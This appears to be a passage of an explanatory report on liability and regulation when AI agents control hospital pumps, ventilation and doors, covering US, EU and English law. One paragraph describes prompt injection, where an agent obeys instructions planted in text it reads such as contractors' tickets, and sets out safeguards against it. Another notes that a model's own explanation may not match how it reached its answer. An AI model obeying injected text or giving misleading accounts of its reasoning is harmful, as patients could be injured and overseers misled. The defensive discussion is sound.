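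Under this advice, a hospital's agent could suggest a cheaper cooling schedule but could not decide whether an isolation room needed its exhaust fan. Staff would also be able to disconnect the agent and run the plant without it. The agencies also recommend limiting outside AI services' connections to the equipment. For example, a hospital could send the agent copies of its sensor readings without giving it a way to send commands back.

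If an engineer had to approve each command, the screen would need to show which room the fan serves, whether a patient is there and how the command would change the room's pressure. Otherwise the engineer could approve the same mistake as in the load-shedding example.

The NCSC gave separate advice in December 2025 on prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions contained in text it reads. The agency warned that developers may never eliminate this problem, because a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. It recommended fixed safeguards outside the model and limits on what the model can do when it reads text from an untrusted source. An agent that reads contractors' maintenance tickets should therefore be unable to unlock a drug room, however well it has performed in tests.

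This advice from the cyber agencies is not law, so a hospital has to follow it only if its contracts, its insurer or another regulation requires it to.

### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than these frameworks by letting software make a treatment decision by itself. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, under a programme that can relax state rules for a limited trial. The company's AI system asks patients about their condition and can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

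The limits make this test much safer than one involving infusions. The system can only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions. The list excludes injections and controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI system.

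The review of 250 cases is a sensible start but would miss rare errors. If doctors found no harmful decisions among them, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. That would mean 120 harmful decisions in 10,000 renewals. Doctronic has also reported that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure does not measure how patients fared.

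Utah's prescription-renewal pilot cannot show whether an agent could run an infusion pump, because the errors differ in how quickly they can cause harm. A wrong renewal may be caught by a pharmacist or at the patient's next appointment, while an error with norepinephrine can cause harm within minutes. Utah can relax its own licensing rules, but it cannot exempt a product from federal device law.

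### The right to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly places requirements on the AI system's provider and the hospital. It comes close to creating a legal right to override AI, but it does not specifically protect a nurse from discipline if her manager thinks she was wrong to do so.

US laws on this subject are narrower. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, requires a licensed professional to make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary, so insurers can't rely on AI alone. Texas allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Neither law clearly lets a bedside nurse stop an agent that is changing a drug's infusion rate, and no known federal law in force gives clinicians a general right to override AI.

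A useful override law would have to cover equipment as well as staff, because a nurse who may legally overrule an agent still cannot protect her patient if the pump accepts commands only from the agent. The law or the hospital's own policy could require a control at the bedside, protect staff who use it in good faith, and require the hospital to review each override. Either one should also allow for mistaken overrides, since nurses in the study by Rosen and colleagues sometimes changed insulin in the wrong direction when they worked by hand.

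### Which rules apply to which action

One agent could take all four actions in the table within a minute, but no single regulator would review them together. The entries are a general guide, and details vary by product and place.

| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a drug rate | Medical device; FDA's closed-loop guidance and IEC 60601-1-10 | Class III device; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Medical device; NHS clinical safety standards in England | No settled way to approve a general agent whose model keeps changing |
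| Silence an alarm | Probably a device if the software interprets patient signals; IEC 60601-1-8 for the alarm system | Device law if the software has a medical purpose; AI Act if a notified body must assess it | Device law if the software has a medical purpose; NHS clinical safety standards in England | Unclear status of an agent that presses the button as a nurse would |
| Cut ventilation | Building and ventilation codes; voluntary cyber advice | National building rules; probably not high-risk under the AI Act | NHS ventilation guidance; voluntary cyber advice | No clinical review of the agent required before it controls a fan |
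| Lock a door | Fire and building codes; not a medical device | National fire rules; the AI Act covers some biometric identification | Fire safety and data protection law | No specific test of whether an agent delays urgent care or traps people |

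## Legal liability and insurance when an automated action causes harm

An agent's mistake may involve several organisations, and an injured patient has to work out which of them to sue and what to prove against each. The answers depend on the country, on who supplied which part, and sometimes on how a regulator reviewed the equipment before it went on sale.

Suppose an AI agent controls insulin for a sedated man in intensive care. It mistakes the previous day's blood sugar result, 22 millimoles per litre, for the current one, which is 8, and raises the infusion from 2 to 8 units an hour. The pump accepts the command because its hard limit is 10. The new rate exceeds the soft limit of 6, but the software linking the agent to the pump confirms the alert automatically and sends a message to the nurse's phone. She is busy with another patient and misses it. By the time anyone tests the man's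 blood, prolonged, severely low blood sugar has caused permanent brain damage.

He has five possible defendants. Against each of them, he must also prove that the mistake or defect caused his injury.

| Defendant | What the patient would try to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor | A careful colleague would have seen the message, or would not have left the agent in control | The nurse had other patients and no warning that this message was urgent |
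| Hospital | Its staff were negligent, or it chose, tested or staffed the system carelessly | It bought reputable equipment and had normal staffing |
| Pump maker | The pump or its warnings were defective | The pump obeyed a command within the hospital's own limits |
| Agent's developer | The agent was defective, or the developer tested it carelessly | The developer never sold it for treating patients |
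| Firm that connected them | It should not have let software confirm the alert | It built what the hospital ordered |

Few courts have ruled on injuries caused by medical AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about drugs, devices and ordinary software.

### Fault and defective products in the US

In the US, the claims against the nurse, doctor and hospital would be for negligence. The patient has to show that they owed him a duty of care, that their care fell below a reasonable professional standard, and that this injured him. He usually needs an expert witness to explain the standard. There is no established practice for supervising an agent that runs infusions, so experts could disagree about how soon a careful nurse would have looked at her phone. The ten-minute median response in the study by Bonafide and colleagues would show what nurses usually do, although a court can decide that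 a common practice is careless.

A hospital generally pays for the negligence of its employees, but many US doctors are not employees. The hospital also has its own duties, such as providing suitable equipment and enough trained staff. If its managers kept the agent running after learning that nurses often missed its messages, the patient might have a stronger case against the hospital than against the nurse.

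He could also sue the companies under product liability law, which covers manufacturing faults, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. In many states, he has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. This could be a rule that makes the agent reject any blood sugar result more than an hour old, or a pump alert that only a person at the bedside can confirm. Both changes look cheap, which would help his claim.

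Product liability law may not apply to the agent, because US courts developed it for physical goods. Software inside a pump counts as part of the pump, but courts have disagreed about software on its own. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This early ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

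If a court decided that the agent was a service, the patient could still sue its developer for negligence, but would have to use documents held by the developer to prove what it did wrong.

### When FDA approval blocks a claim

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. Two Supreme Court cases show that the law's effect depends heavily on how a device reached the market.

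In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that had failed. The FDA had cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older device, through a type of review that took an average of 20 hours. The Court let her claims proceed because that review had not set specific safety requirements for the pacemaker's design.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding device review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not use state law to claim that the approved design or label was unsafe. He could have sued only over a breach of a state duty that matched a federal requirement, for example if the company had not made the catheter to the approved specification.

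Most infusion pumps reach the market through the route at issue in *Lohr*, so the man's claim against the pump maker would probably survive. The developer of an office agent that FDA has never reviewed has no approval to rely on. But if a company obtained premarket approval for a dedicated insulin controller, *Riegel* would block most claims about its design. FDA has a third route, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and courts have rarely considered whether it blocks claims.

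The patient whose controller was reviewed most thoroughly could therefore have the weakest claim against its maker. The Court's majority argued that a jury sees only the injured patient, while FDA also considers the patients whom the device helps. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought Congress had not meant to take away patients' right to compensation. Her objection is especially strong when a controller turns out to have a fault that the review missed. *Riegel* does not protect the hospital, however, so the man could still sue it for negligence.

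### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, would make much of the patient's claim easier. It treats software as a product, even if the hospital only uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless.

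The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. Older products stay under the old rules. If an accident happened in 2028, the new rules could therefore cover the agent while the old ones still covered a pump sold in 2024, unless someone had substantially modified the pump since.

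A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the Directive's recitals, these expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining devices, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. The developer therefore could not escape liability because the nurse missed a message, nor would her mistake reduce its liability to the patient.

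The pump maker's liability depends on how the agent came to control its pump. A court can consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, so a pump that lets any software confirm an alert might itself be defective. But the pump maker is responsible for a defect in the agent only if it authorised or consented to the connection, and providing a data port is not enough.

A firm that connects a general-purpose AI agent to an infusion pump could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the pump and then puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Letting the agent set insulin rates could well meet this test.

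A hospital that only uses products it has bought is not liable under the Directive, though the patient can still sue it under national law. If it builds its own agent, it may be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Public funding would not necessarily exempt it.

### Disclosure, presumptions and updates

The patient cannot see how the agent works internally, so the Directive makes his claim easier to prove in two ways. First, if he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require the company to compile it and present it in a form he can understand. Second, in some situations the court must presume that part of his case is true unless the company proves otherwise.

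| What happens in court | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence | Defect | The developer withholds the agent's log |
| The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The agent lacks a log that the law requires |
| The patient shows that an obvious malfunction injured him | Defect | The pump delivers 80 units an hour when set to 8 |
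| The patient proves a defect that typically causes this kind of injury | Causation | An insulin overdose leads to brain damage from low blood sugar |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the agent used an old result |

For the last row, he would not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes his case hard to prove. The missing-log example will matter more once the AI Act's postponed record-keeping duties apply to medical devices.

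A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. For example, if the agent read dates correctly in January but misread them after the developer switched to a new language model in March, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the product worked in January.

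It might argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This would be difficult to argue because researchers have already documented that clinical agents misuse old results. The Directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product.

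If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. No contract can limit the patient's rights. Patients have three years to start a case once they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

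### How far EU countries have got

EU countries had to put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had draft laws. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government expected to meet the deadline.

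If a country is late in transposing the Directive into national law, the patient generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state.

National laws will also differ. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could help patients but may conflict with the Directive.

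Germany's law, published on 27 October, lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. Those third parties could include the company that supplied the agent's language model. But A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) points out that third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and that the court does not presume a defect if they disclose nothing. A patient who wants the court to be able to presume a defect might therefore do better to sue the model supplier too.

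According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life.

The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on fault-based AI claims in 2025, so most claims against hospitals still depend on national negligence law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive AI liability rules.

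### The position in England

In England, the man would normally sue the NHS trust rather than the nurse. A trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and a national scheme run by NHS Resolution pays the claims. The nurse would not be negligent if a responsible body of nurses would have acted as she did, provided that their practice is logically defensible. The trust could still be at fault for giving her too many patients or failing to test the connection.

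The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". This covers the pump and probably the software inside it. Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) describes the definition as focused on tangible items, so an agent that runs on a distant server probably falls outside it. If so, an injured person would have to prove that the developer was negligent.

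The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes that product liability law include software and AI systems. The Commission, an independent body that recommends law reform, is due to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government does not have to accept it. Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, has to follow the EU Directive.

The Commission also proposes a rule for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective.

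Suppose the man's damages would be £6 million. If the developer accepted the defect, it would pay about £3 million. If it thought it had a 60% chance of rebutting the presumption, its expected cost in court would be 0.4 × £6 million, or £2.4 million, plus legal fees, so it would probably fight. Developers would accept mainly when they thought they were more likely to lose, so a patient with a strong case might receive half what a court would have awarded.

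### Do clinicians carry the blame for software?

Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks". They argue that AI can reduce a clinician's role to a final check while the law still treats the clinician as the decision-maker. The clinician is then liable for a recommendation they don't understand well enough or can't control in practice. If a court blamed the nurse in the insulin case, the developer would also have less reason to fix the agent.

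In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a paper on diagnostic agents in Africa, Brown and Yamoah (2026) observe that accountability usually stays with a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output, and becomes unclear if nobody does. This gives companies a reason to add an approval button. On the 20-patient insulin ward described earlier, nurses would have to press it 5,760 times a day. The button might shift blame to the nurses without preventing any errors.

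Those who favor holding clinicians responsible reply that it protects patients. A nurse or doctor knows the patient, owes him a legal duty and may notice what the software has missed. If clinicians were never responsible for automated treatment, they would have less reason to check it. An injured patient also needs someone he can sue, and the developer may be abroad or bankrupt.

This reply is convincing when the clinician had the time, information and authority to act. If the nurse had read the message and ignored it, she should be held responsible. The reply is much weaker if she was resuscitating someone else. A court could reasonably ask what a careful nurse with the same patients, alarms and screen would have done.

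The hospital often pays as the nurse's employer, but her professional regulator may still investigate her. The law can also discourage people from overruling software. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in written cases. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give unusual care. Real jurors would hear far more evidence than these participants.

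### Who should pay

Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the agent for every hospital. But developers may respond by forbidding medical use in their contracts, and a small company may be unable to pay damages. If the hospital is liable, the patient can easily identify the defendant, which can usually pay. The hospital controls staffing and decides which systems the agent can access, but it cannot fix another company's model.

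A no-fault scheme pays injured patients without anyone having to prove negligence. New Zealand's covers treatment injuries, including some from failed equipment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. Under such a scheme, the man might receive money for his care long before anyone worked out why the agent used the wrong result. Its administrators would still have to decide whether the treatment or the illness injured him. The scheme also gives companies little reason to prevent accidents unless it charges them according to their safety records.

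An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to cover another's losses. It determines which party finally pays and should not affect what the patient receives. Suppose a hospital pays an injured patient $5 million, and the developer has promised to reimburse it only up to one year's fees of $300,000. The hospital then bears 94% of the cost. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital negotiating with a large developer may have little choice but to accept such terms.

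Insurance makes these promises more reliable, but policies may leave gaps. A hospital's malpractice policy might cover the nurse's mistake but not a fault in the building software, and cyber policies often exclude bodily injury. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude injuries linked to generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers will cover lower-risk medical AI, as with the malpractice policy in Utah's pilot.

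One faulty update could also injure many people at once. If it harmed 40 patients who each needed $5 million, the total would be $200 million. A developer with $20 million of insurance and few other assets could pay each patient only about 10% of what they needed. Before connecting an agent to its pumps, a hospital should check the developer's total cover, how many other customers share it, and whether the policy mentions automated treatment.

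### If the agent had slowed a fan or locked a door

Several of the answers would change if the agent had slowed an isolation room's exhaust fan and a man in the next room had developed tuberculosis a year later, or if it had locked a corridor door and delayed a resuscitation team by two minutes, and the patient had died.

| Issue | Insulin overdose | Slowed fan | Locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff most likely to face blame | Nurse or doctor | Facilities engineer | Security or facilities staff |
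| FDA approval as a defence | Possible for the pump or an approved controller | Not normally relevant | Not normally relevant |
| EU Directive | Covers the pump and the agent | Covers the fan controller and the agent | Covers the lock and the agent |
| English 1987 Act | Covers the pump, probably not a remote agent | Covers the fan controller, probably not a remote agent | Covers the lock, probably not a remote agent |
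| Hardest fact to prove | Which part was defective | Where he caught the infection | Whether two minutes made a difference |

The EU Directive covers products installed in buildings. The English Act's definition of goods also includes things attached to land, as Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) notes. If the infected person were a cleaner employed by a US hospital, he would normally receive workers' compensation and could not sue the hospital for negligence, but could still sue the agent's developer.

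Causation would be much harder to prove in both cases. Courts usually ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the injury. If *r*₀ is the risk of the injury without the failure and *r*₁ is the risk with it, then the chance that the failure caused a particular injury is approximately:

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁

The probability that a failure caused a patient's death exceeds one half only if the failure more than doubled the risk of death. Suppose a faulty door delays treatment for a cardiac arrest, raising the risk of death from 80% to 88%. The chance that the door caused a particular death is 8 ÷ 88, or about 9%. Eight of every 100 such patients would die because of the door, but none of their families could prove it by this calculation alone. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but England's highest court refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

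The man with tuberculosis might have better evidence. A court could infer where he caught the disease if his bacteria were genetically almost identical to those of the patient in the isolation room, and the fan's log showed air flowing out of that room while he was next door.

### What the logs would have to prove

In the insulin case, no single company is likely to hold all the evidence.

| Record | Likely holder | What it would help to establish |
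|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent read, with dates and times | Developer or hospital | Whether it had access to the current result of 8 |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Developer | Whether an update had changed how it read dates |
| Commands and replies between the systems | Connecting firm | What confirmed the soft-limit alert |
| Limits applied and insulin delivered | Hospital, from the pump | Whether the man received 8 units an hour |
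| When the message reached the phone and when the nurse opened it | Hospital | How long she had to act |
| Staffing, other alarms and blood tests | Hospital | What else she was doing and when his blood sugar fell |

The clocks on all the devices must agree, because if the pump's clock is ten minutes fast, its log may show an alert at 14:12 that the nurse apparently opened on her phone at 14:05. The hospital should also save a copy of what the agent read, because staff may later correct the patient's record.

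The agent's own explanation is weak evidence because a language model can give a plausible reason that does not match how it reached its answer. Running the model again may produce a different command, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version involved. A contract should therefore require the supplier to preserve that version, or at least give investigators access to it, after a serious accident.

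Companies may resist sharing such records. In the SAM interviews, Sujan and colleagues heard that manufacturers might delay an investigation to protect their reputation, and one developer said training data could be too valuable to share freely. The hospital should secure its right to the logs before it connects the agent, because it will have less bargaining power after an accident.

The hospital also has to keep its records until the deadline for claims has passed. A building system may overwrite its data after a few months, so the record of a fan's speed could be gone before someone in the next room starts to cough.
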